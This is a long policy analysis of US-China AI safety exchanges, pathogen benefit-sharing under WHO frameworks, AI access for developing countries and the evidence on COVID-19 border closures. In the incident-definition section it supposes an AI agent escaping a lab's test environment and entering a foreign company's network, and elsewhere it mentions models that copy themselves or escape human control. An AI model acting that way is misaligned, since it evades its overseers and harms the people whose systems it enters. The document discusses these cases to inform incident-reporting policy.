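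Proponents of technical exchanges prefer them to negotiations for practical reasons. An exchange lets both sides adopt a useful safety measure right away, whereas in a negotiation each side holds the measure back until the other offers something in return. Politicians who disagree on other issues, such as whether to tighten chip controls, can still support an exchange. Proponents cite as a model the 2024 statement in which Joe Biden and Xi Jinping each affirmed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The two governments negotiated when and how to announce this, but each had already adopted the policy for its own reasons.

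MacCarthy and Schonander also want each delegation to include both senior officials and technical experts, to avoid another mismatch like the one in 2024, when American technical experts faced Chinese diplomats. Keeping the subjects apart has proved harder than they hoped. The first official dialogue under the new arrangement took place within the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

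Ruling out negotiation also rules out some worthwhile measures. Suppose a measure costs 10 million dollars and prevents 6 million dollars of harm at home and another 6 million in the rival country. Either government would lose 4 million by acting alone. If both act, each pays 10 million and avoids 12 million, so both gain 2 million. To get that gain, each government has to make its action conditional on the other's, which is the kind of arrangement MacCarthy and Schonander exclude. Such a promise is worth little, however, while neither side can check whether the other is keeping it.

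Open-weight models are the most important case. MacCarthy and Schonander would let specialists discuss how to make them more secure, but they oppose pressing China to stop releasing them. Beijing would see such pressure as an attempt to hold back its companies, and Washington itself encourages open models. Their approach excludes the agreement Mallaby most wants and leaves his problem to engineers, who would have to invent safeguards that users can't remove. MacCarthy and Schonander acknowledge that nobody has done this yet.

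### Which subjects rivals can share

In the two-country example, sharing stopped being worthwhile once h, the harm a country expects from what it reveals, became too large. Two studies from 2025 help show how this harm varies with the subject.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, by Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and 20 co-authors, examines four areas of safety work. For each, they asked whether cooperation could advance the world's most capable AI, help a rival catch up, expose other secrets, or give a hostile partner a chance to do damage. They all worked at Western institutions, and they based their answers on argument and historical comparison, without an experiment or survey.

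| Area | Example of joint work | Main danger | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Confirming how much computing power a developer used | Inspectors learn about hardware and security, or a partner hides a flaw in the tool | Lower |
| Protocols | Agreeing on a definition of an AI incident | A government bends the standard to favour its companies | Lower |
| Infrastructure | Building a shared computing cluster | A partner uses it to develop dangerous systems or tampers with it | Higher |
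| Evaluations | Testing models for dangerous capabilities | Test methods also help developers improve those capabilities | Higher |

Verification looks easier because the parties can agree in advance what each may learn. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries let foreign aircraft photograph their territory, but only with sensors of a fixed resolution. A similar tool for AI might confirm that a training run stayed below an agreed size without revealing anything about the model. To keep a partner from hiding a way to cheat in such tools, Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing them in public and paying outsiders to find flaws. Although verification is the safest subject to discuss, many of these methods are not yet ready for use in a treaty.

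The other study, *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), examined where the two countries' views already overlap. In April 2024, the researchers collected 30 Chinese and 14 American documents, including laws, standards and company papers. They read each document line by line in its original language and sorted 430 quotations by the risk or policy they concerned. Two authors then separately rated the overlap on each topic as strong, moderate or weak, and settled their differences by discussion. They did not formally measure how often they agreed.

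| Overlap | Risks | Policies |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Users know too little about a system; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
| Moderate | Bias; poor robustness; unexplained decisions; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Testing models, including by simulated attack; outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks |
| Weak | Loss of privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; liability; limits on data or computing power; pilot projects |

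American and Chinese concerns overlap most on ordinary product safety, where a failure to cooperate would do the least harm. On dangerous capabilities, the two countries often used similar words for different concerns. In American documents, the question was whether a model makes it easier to build a biological or chemical weapon than an internet search does. A Chinese state-linked institute tested models for hazardous chemicals, but it classified the subject as illegal content, along with gambling and pornography. American documents also had far more coverage of models that copy themselves or escape human control.

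These findings are now dated. Of the 189 American quotations, 161 came from the executive branch, many of them from a Biden order that Trump has since rescinded. According to the column in Jewish World Review, Concordia AI found that Chinese concern has also shifted, from what AI systems say to what they do, which brings it closer to the American concern with dangerous capabilities. The study is still a useful warning that negotiators should check what the other side means by a shared term.

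### A low-risk subject: defining an incident

Suppose an AI agent escapes a test environment at an American lab and enters a Chinese company's network. Before either government can rely on a warning about this, the two must agree on whether an intrusion counts if it does no damage, how serious an incident must be, who has to warn whom, and how quickly. A definition that covers every software fault would produce so many warnings that the important ones would be hard to find, while requiring proof of damage would delay warnings until it was too late.

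The four questions from Bucknall and colleagues raise few difficulties here. The definition doesn't help anyone build a stronger model, and it can be based on knowledge both sides already have. The content of a particular warning is the sensitive part. A description of how the agent got in could help another attacker, but the Chinese company needs some of it to repair its network. The governments could agree to first send the time, the affected system and the steps taken to stop the agent, and then send the technical details in a restricted second message.

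China may have more to teach on this subject. RAND, an American research organisation, noted in *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) that all three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of incident reporting. A shared definition would also partly address Xiao's fear that a government will mistake a malfunction for an attack. But an attacker can still claim that its software malfunctioned, and a government embarrassed by an accident may keep quiet, as some have about disease outbreaks.

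In September 2026 China and the United States agreed to set up an AI incident channel, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). By mid-November they had not said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). An incident channel is the easiest subject for them to cooperate on, but it still takes more work than the announcement suggests.

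### A delicate subject: testing for dangerous capabilities

To test whether a model can help with a cyberattack, testers write tasks, look for ways to get the model's best performance, score the results, and decide what score should delay a release. Some of these steps would help a rival much more than others.

Methods for getting the best performance out of a model are among the most sensitive parts of safety testing to share. Testers once found that telling a model to "think step by step" made it much better at many tasks, and developers have since built that instruction into products. Sharing a set of hard hacking tasks is also risky, because a developer can use the scores to guide training. Specialists can more safely compare which dangers they test for, how they keep test questions out of training data, and what they do when a model crosses a threshold. They can also share software for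 running tests without sharing the tasks.

Withholding the sensitive parts is also risky. A lab that doesn't know how to draw out a model's best performance may conclude that the model is harmless and release it, and users may then discover capabilities the lab missed. If the weights are open, the lab can't undo the release. Sheehan regards such exchanges as "delicate but doable", and would move to broader discussion of testing if the details proved too risky. The US government has at least accepted testing as a topic. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026).

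RAND objects that many safety methods also make AI more capable. Training a model on human ratings can make it follow democratic values or Communist Party ideology equally well. Research into how models work internally has occasionally led to more efficient designs, which would be especially valuable to Chinese labs short of chips. RAND also objects that sharing "seatbelts and brakes" may encourage people to drive faster. A Chinese army with more controllable AI might use it in more weapons. American officials once refused to share locks for nuclear weapons with Pakistan because they feared it would then keep its weapons at higher readiness. They had shared the basic design with the Soviet Union because accidental launches threatened both countries.

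Sheehan answers RAND's first objection by comparing the gains in safety and capability. He writes that if a method made a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable, Americans would probably want even their adversaries to adopt it. This is a good reply, although his figures are only an illustration and nobody has a common scale for measuring the two gains.

It doesn't settle the second objection, which is about how much people use the system. Suppose "25 per cent safer" means a quarter fewer accidents per use. The total number of accidents still falls unless use rises by more than a third, since 0.75 × 1.33 is about 1. A method that makes a chatbot less likely to explain how to build a weapon probably wouldn't increase use that much, because people already use chatbots heavily. But if a method led an army to trust AI with weapons it now keeps under human control, use could rise by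 far more than a third.

RAND therefore prefers to start with less technical subjects, such as incident reporting and risk management, while Sheehan would also share some test methods. RAND concedes that Chinese researchers will probably discover most of the same techniques eventually, but it thinks a lead of even a few months could matter if progress speeds up. That delay matters for safety too, because Chinese labs will release models without these techniques until they discover them independently.

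## The case for access in return for sharing

Most countries have neither frontier models nor companies that develop new vaccines. They may still have something the technology's owners need, such as samples of a new virus, and they bear much of the risk if the technology fails or never reaches them. Many of their governments offer to share what they have in return for a guaranteed share of the products. They regard withholding as a legitimate way to get that guarantee, because they have little else to bargain with. Indonesia tried withholding in 2007, and negotiators still argue over the questions it raised.

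### Indonesia's refusal

For about 50 years before the dispute, countries sent influenza viruses free of charge to laboratories working with the World Health Organization (WHO). The laboratories tracked how the viruses were changing and passed suitable strains to vaccine companies. No treaty required countries to take part.

Indonesia found its first human cases of H5N1, a bird flu virus, in July 2005. By early 2007 more people had died of it there than in any other country, according to CIDRAP News' *System for global pandemic vaccine development challenged* (2007). CIDRAP News' *Indonesia details reasons for withholding H5N1 viruses* (2008) summarises a later account of what went wrong by four Indonesian scientists and officials, including the health minister. Until the end of 2006 the government sent all its patients' specimens to laboratories in the United States and Hong Kong. WHO had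 promised in 2005 that its laboratories would ask a country's permission before publishing results or passing samples on. But from April 2006 foreign scientists presented analyses of Indonesian viruses at conferences without asking or telling Indonesia. Others invited Indonesian colleagues as co-authors only when the papers were nearly finished.

In May 2006 the virus infected eight members of one family and killed seven, raising fears that a pandemic had begun. Critics attacked Indonesia for letting only a small circle of researchers see the genetic data. In response, the government made its sequences public, but it also began confirming cases in its own laboratories. Late that year a journalist told officials that an Australian company planned to make a vaccine from an Indonesian virus. Indonesia expected that it could not afford the vaccine, and in January 2007 it decided to stop sending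 samples.

Despite the refusal, Indonesia was still willing to trade in viruses. In February 2007, on the same day it announced the refusal, the government announced a deal with the American company Baxter, according to Time's *A New Flu Fight*. Baxter would develop a vaccine from Indonesian strains and help the country learn to manufacture it.

Indonesia claimed sovereignty over the samples under the Convention on Biological Diversity, a 1992 treaty that lets states set terms for access to their genetic resources. The United States replied that the International Health Regulations, the binding rules on reporting outbreaks, required countries to share samples "without preconditions". Fidler (2008), in *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy*, found Indonesia's legal position plausible because the revised Regulations, which took effect only in June 2007, require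 countries to provide "public health information" and never expressly mention samples. But he thought the Convention fit the case poorly because it protects resources that countries want to conserve, whereas H5N1 had invaded Indonesia and everyone wanted to be rid of it.

Money alone did not end the dispute. In March 2007 the United States and Japan offered $18 million to help six developing countries, including Indonesia, build vaccine factories and a stockpile, but Indonesia still refused to share viruses. In May WHO's members passed a resolution linking virus sharing to fair access to vaccines. Indonesia resumed some sharing that September, according to *Sharing H5N1 Viruses to Stop a Global Influenza Pandemic*, but the two sides took four more years to agree on general terms.

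The tactic won Indonesia a negotiation that years of appeals had not produced, but it carried considerable risk. If H5N1 had begun to spread easily between people in 2007, other countries would have had less warning and older strains to make vaccines from, and Indonesians would probably have been among the first to die. Western governments also feared it would set a precedent for what some called "viral blackmail", according to *Health Diplomacy and the Enduring Relevance of Foreign Policy Interests*.

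### What the 2011 influenza framework requires

The agreement that followed, WHO's *Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework* (2011), puts sharing viruses and sharing benefits "on an equal footing". Two standard contracts set out most of the duties, one for laboratories in WHO's network and the other for outside recipients such as vaccine companies.

| Who | Main duties | Complaint it answers |
|---|---|---|
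| Countries | Promptly send samples from all cases of H5N1 and similar viruses, where feasible, and accept that WHO laboratories may pass them on under contract | Other countries' fear of losing sight of the virus |
| Laboratories in the network | Record every transfer, involve and credit scientists from the country of origin, and refrain from patenting the samples | Foreign scientists used samples without permission |
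| Makers of vaccines and antiviral drugs | Choose at least two of six commitments to supply products or license technology | Poorer countries could not afford the products |
| Companies that use the network | Together pay half of its running costs each year | Companies got the samples free |

WHO's *Standard Material Transfer Agreement 1 (SMTA 1)* sets out the duties of laboratories, and WHO's second standard contract sets out those of manufacturers. A vaccine company may promise to donate at least 10 per cent of its output during a pandemic, or to reserve at least 10 per cent for WHO to buy at affordable prices, though WHO can accept anything from 5 to 20 per cent. The company could also fulfil its contract without reserving any vaccine, by supplying antiviral drugs on similar terms or by licensing its technology to manufacturers in developing countries, with or without royalties. It may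 pass samples only to recipients who have also signed a contract with WHO. Disputes that the parties cannot settle go to binding arbitration.

The companies pay every year, whether or not there is a pandemic. Together they cover half the network's running cost, which was about $56.5 million in 2010, so their share came to about $28 million a year. WHO uses the money for work such as strengthening laboratories and surveillance in poorer countries.

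By 2026 companies had paid $350 million and signed more than 100 contracts, according to WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation*. The contracts secured about 11 per cent of future pandemic vaccine production. If the world made 4 billion doses in the first year of an influenza pandemic, that share would be 440 million doses. At two doses each, they would protect 220 million people, fewer than live in Nigeria. The payments have bought laboratory equipment and training, but companies have not yet had to supply the promised doses in a pandemic.

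The framework also has two large gaps. It covers only influenza viruses that could cause a pandemic, so it gave nobody a claim on COVID-19 vaccines. Its contracts cover physical samples and the genetic material extracted from them, but not genetic sequences, the strings of letters that describe a virus's genes. Negotiators left sequences for later discussion in 2011, and the omission mattered more as companies learned to work from sequences alone. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine within days after Chinese scientists published the virus's sequence in January 2020, without needing a sample from China.

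### The Pandemic Agreement and its missing annex

During COVID-19, rich countries bought up most of the early vaccines, and COVAX, the joint purchasing scheme, could not make up the shortfall. WHO's members then began negotiating a pandemic treaty. On 19 May 2025, a committee of the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, approved the text by 124 votes to none. Eleven countries abstained, including Italy, Poland, Russia and Iran. The full Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement by consensus the next day.

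The Agreement demands more than the influenza framework. In a pandemic emergency, each participating manufacturer is to give WHO rapid access to a target of 20 per cent of its vaccines, treatments and tests as it produces them. The manufacturer must donate at least 10 per cent of its production and reserves the rest of the 20 per cent for WHO at affordable prices. In the example above, a full 20 per cent would provide 800 million doses, enough for 400 million people.

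None of this applies yet, because the negotiators left the hardest part to a separate annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS). The annex is to explain how countries share samples and sequences and how companies commit to the promised shares. Countries cannot sign or ratify the Agreement until the Assembly adopts the annex (WHO, 2026), and the Agreement takes effect only after 60 of them have ratified it.

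On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from WHO and told officials to stop negotiating the Agreement. The withdrawal took effect in January 2026. American companies could still sign contracts, because WHO makes these with manufacturers rather than governments, but the US government would have no duty under the treaty to let the doses leave the country.

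The United States has meanwhile made its own agreements with Nigeria and Zambia, and *A Closer Look* (Patnaik, 2026) introduces a collection of their terms on specimens and biological data. Such deals can coexist with a WHO system. The influenza framework allows a country to give viruses directly to anyone, provided that WHO's laboratories get the same material as a priority. But bilateral deals weaken the bargaining position of developing countries as a group. A company that can get a virus through its own government has less reason to promise doses to WHO, just as Baxter could deal with Indonesia while WHO went without samples.

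### When a company must sign

Developing countries want every user to accept a binding contract before receiving a sample or sequence. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) reports that more than 80 states submitted draft standard contracts in December 2025. The European Union and other industrialised countries objected to applying the full terms from the earliest stage of research, whoever the user is and whether or not a product results. They prefer an annex that sets minimum requirements, which WHO would use as the basis for negotiating individual agreements.

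The two sides disagree mostly about how early contracts bind and how much they leave open, though reports of the dispute can make them sound further apart. Cullinan (2026), in *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*, writes that the EU opposes standard contracts and that its chief negotiator has criticised a "transactional approach". However, the EU's own proposal of July 2026 includes binding contracts, as Buder explains.

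A company needs the supplier's cooperation to get a virus, but once it has a patented vaccine and rich customers waiting, the supplier has little left to withhold. The African countries therefore told the Assembly in May 2026 that delaying contracts until products exist "is procrastination", according to *WHA79* (Rodrigues and Ramakrishnan, 2026), a report for the advocacy group Third World Network. Indonesia answered the charge of being transactional by saying there was "nothing unusual about wanting to know what each side has committed to".

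### Who controls the sequences

A benefit-sharing contract is useless if a company can get the same sequence without signing one. The African countries propose a "federated model", in which countries or regions keep the samples and data themselves. A manufacturer would have to accept the national or regional database's terms and sign a benefit-sharing contract with WHO before seeing the data. The EU's "hybrid model" would instead connect existing laboratories and databases under common rules, with several routes of access.

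Both models would attach a permanent identifier to each sample and to every sequence made from it. The identifier would show where a sequence came from but would not by itself oblige users to pay. If users can download sequences anonymously, nobody knows whom to ask for payment. Pakistan wants to ban anonymous access for this reason, and told the Assembly that a hybrid system would preserve "the commercial privileges of a handful of manufacturers".

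Scientists compare thousands of genetic sequences from many countries to see how an outbreak is spreading, so they have reason to worry about closed databases. If each country kept its own data under its own rules, a researcher might need dozens of permissions for one analysis. A registration valid in every database would remove much of this burden while still identifying users. However, countries that want to approve each request themselves would have to give up some control.

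### When the benefits begin

The promised 20 per cent applies only in a pandemic emergency, while the duty to share would begin much earlier. According to *WHO* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), a report for Third World Network on the September 2026 round, some developed countries wanted access to pathogens that could cause an international emergency short of a pandemic, but would not promise products at that stage. One delegate from a developing country replied that his side could not accept a duty to share without early benefits. These benefits matter especially to the country where an outbreak starts, since it needs vaccines and tests before the disease reaches other countries.

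Negotiators also disagree on how quickly a country must report a discovery. Many developed countries propose notifying WHO within 24 hours of identifying a pathogen with pandemic potential. The EU fears that a government might otherwise keep quiet by arguing that nobody is in danger yet. Other countries want to assess the risk first, because scientists may find such a virus in remote wildlife, where it poses no immediate threat to people. Countries also disagree on whether the list of pathogens should be exhaustive. Most developed countries want a definition "including" the listed pathogens, which leaves room for more, while many developing countries want one "comprised of" them, so that they know exactly what they have agreed to share.

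### Does bargaining delay the science?

Brazil's experience with Zika supports the objection that conditions on access slow research. In 2016, Brazilian law on genetic resources delayed the transfer of Zika samples to foreign scientists, according to *Application of the Nagoya Protocol to veterinary pathogens*. The virus then spread to Puerto Rico, where American government researchers could easily collect it without Brazil's permission, so Brazil gained nothing from delaying the research.

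James Love, who runs the advocacy group Knowledge Ecology International, wants poorer countries to get the products. But drawing on such cases, he argues in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations* (2026) that withholding samples gives little leverage, because companies can often find another source, and that it obstructs the collaboration that speeds up new vaccines. Supplying a first sample is close to a best-effort good, since one country's sample can be enough for everybody. Indonesia had unusual leverage because H5N1 was evolving within its borders and nobody could follow those strains without its help. When a virus spreads fast, many countries soon become possible suppliers. If a second source appears after three weeks, a company has to decide whether that head start is worth a fifth of its output.

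*Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that Pakistan replied to this argument in November 2026. Pakistan said that "availability somewhere" is not the same as timely and lawful access, and that countries will share quickly "when they can see what comes back". This is a good answer for the first weeks of an outbreak, when a single country may have the only samples and its willingness to report matters most, but it is less convincing once the virus has spread.

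Love would attach the obligation to the product instead. Governments decide whether a company may sell a vaccine, so they could require it to reserve doses as a condition of approval, whatever samples or sequences the company used. Nobody would have to trace a sequence through a laboratory, and scientists could share data freely. But the governments with the most power over manufacturers are those of the largest markets, mostly the rich countries that poorer ones no longer trust to act for them. A treaty could oblige them to impose the condition, but the United States would not be a party.

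### Do guaranteed shares discourage innovation?

Companies invest in vaccines partly because they expect to sell them, and a compulsory donation reduces that return. Suppose a company makes 100 doses at $5 each and could sell them all for $20, for a profit of $1,500. If it donates 10 and sells another 10 to WHO at $7, its profit falls by 22 per cent, to $1,170. The loss is greater for a small firm that has a single product and has not yet recovered its research spending. Buder reports that the EU and its allies also expect heavy obligations to drive companies and scientists out of the system, which the treaty allows by referring to "participating" manufacturers.

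The drug industry prefers voluntary commitments. *Pandemic preparedness*, by the international federation of drug manufacturers (IFPMA), cites the Berlin Declaration, in which companies pledge to reserve part of their production for priority groups in lower-income countries. IFPMA acknowledges that these countries faced significant gaps and delays in access during COVID-19. Burkina Faso and others argue that the pandemic exposed the limits of voluntary commitments, since a company can drop its pledge when rich governments offer the most for its doses.

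WHO has signed more than 100 contracts under the influenza framework, which is evidence that binding terms need not drive companies away. However, the framework's terms are lighter, and companies could choose the commitments that suited them. Governments could also pay for the donated doses, or count them against the public money that many vaccine developers receive. Either approach would protect the incentive to innovate, but taxpayers in rich countries would bear the cost, which may be why those countries' negotiators prefer to discuss flexibility.

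### Talks in late 2026

The negotiators missed their first deadline. On 1 May 2026 they agreed to ask for more time, and later that month the Assembly extended the talks by a year. In its decision, the Assembly expressly told them to develop "legally binding contracts", which makes a purely voluntary system harder to defend.

The ninth round ended on 13 November 2026 without an agreement. The Brazilian co-chair reported considerable progress on both access and benefits, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026), and his French colleague called the talks remarkably constructive. Delegates met informally in early December and plan further rounds in January, February and March. They aim to finish in time for the Assembly of May 2027, two years after it adopted the Agreement. Ratification would take more time, so the promised shares would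 not be available for a pandemic that began soon afterwards.

### The equivalent demand in AI

Developing countries make a similar demand for computing power and AI models. A United Nations advisory body reported in 2024 that none of the 100 leading computing clusters able to train large models was in a developing country. It also found that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, belonged to none of seven major international AI governance initiatives. In April 2025, African governments meeting in Kigali called for a $60 billion fund to develop AI on the continent, including its computing infrastructure. These governments want capacity they control because access through a foreign company can end suddenly, as users of two Anthropic models found in June 2026.

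China has taken up their cause. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with headquarters in Shanghai, and offered to share Chinese experience and products with other countries, especially developing ones. He warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and named the shortage of chips as an obstacle. China would benefit from such an organisation because it wants fewer limits on its own access to chips and has models to offer to countries that might otherwise rely on American ones.

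Li proposed wider access but did not specify what countries would give in return, which the PABS negotiators have spent years trying to define. Developing countries can offer data in languages that models handle badly, but AI companies can train a frontier model without any one country's data. These countries have more leverage over safety, because their governments could report AI incidents, stop smugglers from reselling chips, and keep local developers from releasing dangerous model weights. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and to accept inspections, in exchange for promised access to peaceful nuclear technology. A comparable AI agreement would give countries access to the technology in return for restraint in how they use and spread it.

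The form of access would matter more than it does for vaccines, because a country could use donated chips to train a dangerous model but can't easily turn a donated dose against the donor. A supplier could reduce that risk by keeping the chips in its own data centres and renting out their use, or by offering a model only through an online service. It could then watch for misuse and cut off a recipient, but recipients would remain dependent on it. Open-weight models, many of them Chinese, avoid that dependence, but nobody can withdraw access from a user who breaks the bargain.

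## Do closed borders keep a shared danger out?

More evidence exists on closing borders to people than on any other national restriction, because nearly every government tried it within a few months in 2020.

WHO's *International Health Regulations (2005)* do not forbid border closures. Article 43 lets a government go further than WHO recommends, as long as its measure restricts travel no more than reasonably available alternatives that would protect people as well. The government must base its decision on scientific principles, the available evidence and any advice from WHO. If it refuses entry to travellers or delays them for more than 24 hours, it generally has to inform WHO within 48 hours, explain its reasons, and review the measure within three months. WHO can ask the government to reconsider but cannot make it do so.

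WHO advised against travel restrictions when it declared COVID-19 an international emergency on 30 January 2020, but governments imposed them anyway. By 5 February, countries with at least a fifth of the world's population had barred travellers from particular places, usually China. By 19 March, countries with at least a fifth of the world's population had closed to nearly all foreigners, according to *Quasi-experimental evaluation of national border closures on COVID-19 transmission* (Poirier, Rogers Van Katwyk and colleagues, 2023).

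### Why a ban mostly buys time

Suppose cases of a new disease double every three days, and a country blocks 90 per cent of the infected travellers who would have arrived. Its epidemic starts at a tenth of the size it would have had. Ten is a little more than three doublings (2 × 2 × 2 = 8), so the epidemic makes up the difference in about ten days. In general, if a ban blocks a share b of infections and cases double every T days, the delay is

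T × log₂(1/(1 − b))

| Infected arrivals blocked | Delay if cases double every 3 days | Delay if cases double every 10 days |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 days | 10 days |
| 90% | 10 days | 33 days |
| 99% | 20 days | 66 days |

Raising the cut in travel from 90 to 99 per cent is very hard, since most bans exempt a country's own citizens, and it delays the faster disease by only another ten days. The ban also does nothing to slow the spread inside the country. *Lessons from past pandemics* reviews a model of the 2009 influenza pandemic in which cutting air travel from infected regions by 99 per cent would have delayed Hong Kong's peak by up to two weeks but reduced the size of the epidemic by less than 10 per cent.

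The result is different if each infected person infects fewer than one other on average, because every chain of infection then dies out. If the average is 0.8, one infected traveller leads to 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 cases in total, counting the traveller. A ban that stops 90 per cent of infected travellers, cutting arrivals from ten a day to one, would therefore cut new cases from about 50 a day to about five for as long as it lasts. Closing the border helps most when a country has already almost stopped the disease at home.

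### What the studies measured

Chinazzi, Davis and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of travel restrictions*, simulated the start of the pandemic in more than 3,200 areas, linked by data on flights and ground travel. They adjusted the model until it matched the infections that travellers had carried abroad. They found that cutting off Wuhan on 23 January 2020 delayed the epidemic elsewhere in mainland China by only about three days, because infected people had already reached other cities. Other countries gained more, receiving 77 per cent fewer cases from mainland China in early February than they otherwise would have. With cases doubling every 4.2 days, as in the model, a reduction of that size amounts to a delay of about nine days. The number of exported cases rose again within a few weeks as outbreaks grew in Shanghai, Beijing and other cities.

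The model also tested cuts in all travel to and from mainland China, with and without measures that made the virus spread less easily. It gave these numbers of cases reaching other countries each day by 1 March:

| Cut in travel | Transmission unchanged | Transmission reduced by 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 170 | 26 |
| 90% | 35 | 5 |

In a simulation, a modest reduction in transmission combined with a weak travel limit did slightly better than a 90 per cent travel cut alone. The simulation relied on early guesses about the virus, but we would expect this pattern from exponential growth.

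How much arrivals matter also depends on how much disease a country already has. In *Effect of internationally imported cases on internal spread of COVID-19* (2020), Russell and colleagues estimated how many infections travellers would have brought to each country without restrictions, and compared this with the number of new infections inside it. If people had travelled as much as in 2019, arrivals would have made up more than 10 per cent of new cases in 102 of 136 countries in May 2020. By September they would have made up no more than 10 per cent in 106 of 162 countries. With the lower travel volumes of 2020, the estimated share in September was below 1 per cent in 44 countries. Russell and colleagues concluded that strict limits made sense mainly for countries with few cases and many arrivals, or where the epidemic was close to growing exponentially.

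The least favourable findings on border closures come from *Did border closures slow SARS-CoV-2?* (2022). Shiraef, Friesen and colleagues recorded more than 1,000 closures and analysed 185 countries and territories week by week until April 2021. They matched each place that closed its border with similar places that had not, taking account of wealth, age, testing and domestic restrictions, and compared how fast new cases were growing two weeks later. Domestic lockdowns lowered their transformed measure of case growth by 0.67, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.22 to 1.11. Neither complete nor partial border closures had a detectable effect. The researchers were surprised to find that this was also true of islands.

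That result doesn't contradict the models as much as it seems to. Governments imposed most complete closures in March 2020, when the virus was already spreading inside many of the countries concerned and a closure should, by the models' arithmetic, do least. The strictest closures, which admitted only essential travellers, were associated with slower growth, but there were just 24 of them and the estimate is too uncertain to distinguish a large benefit from none. Comparing countries is also difficult because nearly all of them closed their borders at about the same time, and because one country's closure can protect its neighbours too.

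Poirier and colleagues studied only the first 22 weeks of 2020, in 166 countries, and found somewhat more benefit than Shiraef and colleagues did. The bans on particular countries in place by early February did not slow the virus worldwide, but after the wave of total closures in March, the average number of people each case infected fell by about 0.6. Transmission fell after 41 of the 103 total closures they could analyse and rose after 28, and closing after 21 March made a good result less likely. But many countries also closed schools and workplaces in those weeks, and the researchers acknowledge that they could not fully separate the effects. Shiraef and colleagues did control for domestic lockdowns, so some of the benefit that Poirier and colleagues found was probably due to lockdowns.

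### New Zealand, Australia and Taiwan

The best case for closed borders comes from New Zealand, Australia and Taiwan, which kept COVID-19 out, or nearly out, for most of two years. Excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number predicted from earlier years, allow a good comparison between countries because they don't depend on how much each one tested. By WHO's estimates, New Zealand and Australia each had about 28 fewer deaths a year per 100,000 people than expected in 2020 and 2021, partly because influenza almost disappeared. Britain had about 109 more than expected and the United States about 140 more. If New Zealand had done as badly as Britain, about 14,000 more of its 5 million people would have died over the two years. WHO published no estimate for Taiwan, but it recorded only seven COVID-19 deaths in 2020 among more than 23 million people.

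Taiwan, New Zealand and Australia all acted early. Taiwanese officials began checking passengers from Wuhan on 31 December 2019. New Zealand shut out nearly all foreigners on 19 March 2020, when it had 28 confirmed cases and no deaths. A strict lockdown then ended local transmission by June. *Early analysis of the Australian COVID-19 epidemic* reports that travellers accounted for a large share of Australia's first cases. The Australian government barred most foreigners and soon required returning residents to quarantine in hotels.

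Quarantine mattered as much as the closures, because citizens kept coming home, some of them infected. *EpiRegress*, a study of methods for estimating transmission, calculated that every hundred infected arrivals directly caused about two local cases in New Zealand, four in the Australian state of New South Wales and ten in Taiwan. Chinazzi and colleagues estimated that, without precautions, a hundred infected people would have passed the virus to more than 250 others. But even a small leak could be disastrous. In mid-2020 the virus escaped from quarantine hotels in Melbourne and caused a wave in which nearly 800 people died.

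Being an island helped Taiwan, since almost everyone arrives through a few airports and ports where officials can test and quarantine them. But many islands closed their borders without measurable benefit, so geography cannot be the whole explanation. Taiwan was also badly exposed, as Chinazzi and colleagues estimated that before the Wuhan travel ban, nearly one in ten infected travellers leaving mainland China would have gone there. It still got through 2020 without a national lockdown, which suggests that strict border control and careful contact tracing can sometimes replace much harsher measures at home.

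These governments also kept their borders largely closed until most adults had been able to get vaccinated, so many people had some protection when they were first exposed to the virus. A delay of ten days would not have achieved that. A delay that short can still help if a government uses it to prepare hospitals or begin testing, but many governments in early 2020 did little with the time.

### What closed borders cost

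International tourist arrivals fell by about a billion in 2020, or nearly three quarters, and countries lost an estimated $1.3 trillion in earnings from foreign visitors. Closures caused only part of this loss, because many people would have stayed at home anyway. Trade in goods was disrupted less, since most governments let freight through. But at one point about 400,000 seafarers were stuck on ships after their contracts had ended, because they could not go ashore or fly home.

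Migrants had the least choice. The International Organization for Migration counted at least 2.75 million stranded by July 2020, many without work or a legal right to stay. Families also spent months or years apart. Australia barred most citizens from leaving without permission, and in May 2021 it briefly threatened those returning from India with prison. New Zealand allotted scarce quarantine rooms partly by lottery, and its High Court later ruled that the system had unjustifiably kept some citizens from coming home.

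New Zealand saved enough lives to make a strong case for accepting such harms. The case is much weaker for a country that already had thousands of infections, because closing its borders would cause most of the same harms but delay the outbreak by only days. Quarantine also costs money, but it doesn't separate families indefinitely, and it works on citizens and foreigners alike.

### The Omicron bans

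In November 2021 scientists in Botswana and South Africa noticed a coronavirus variant with unusually many mutations. South Africa reported it to WHO on 24 November and announced it publicly the next day. That evening Britain said it would stop flights from six southern African countries. WHO named the variant Omicron on 26 November, and European Union governments agreed on similar restrictions the same day. From 29 November the United States barred most foreigners who had recently been in any of eight countries in the region.

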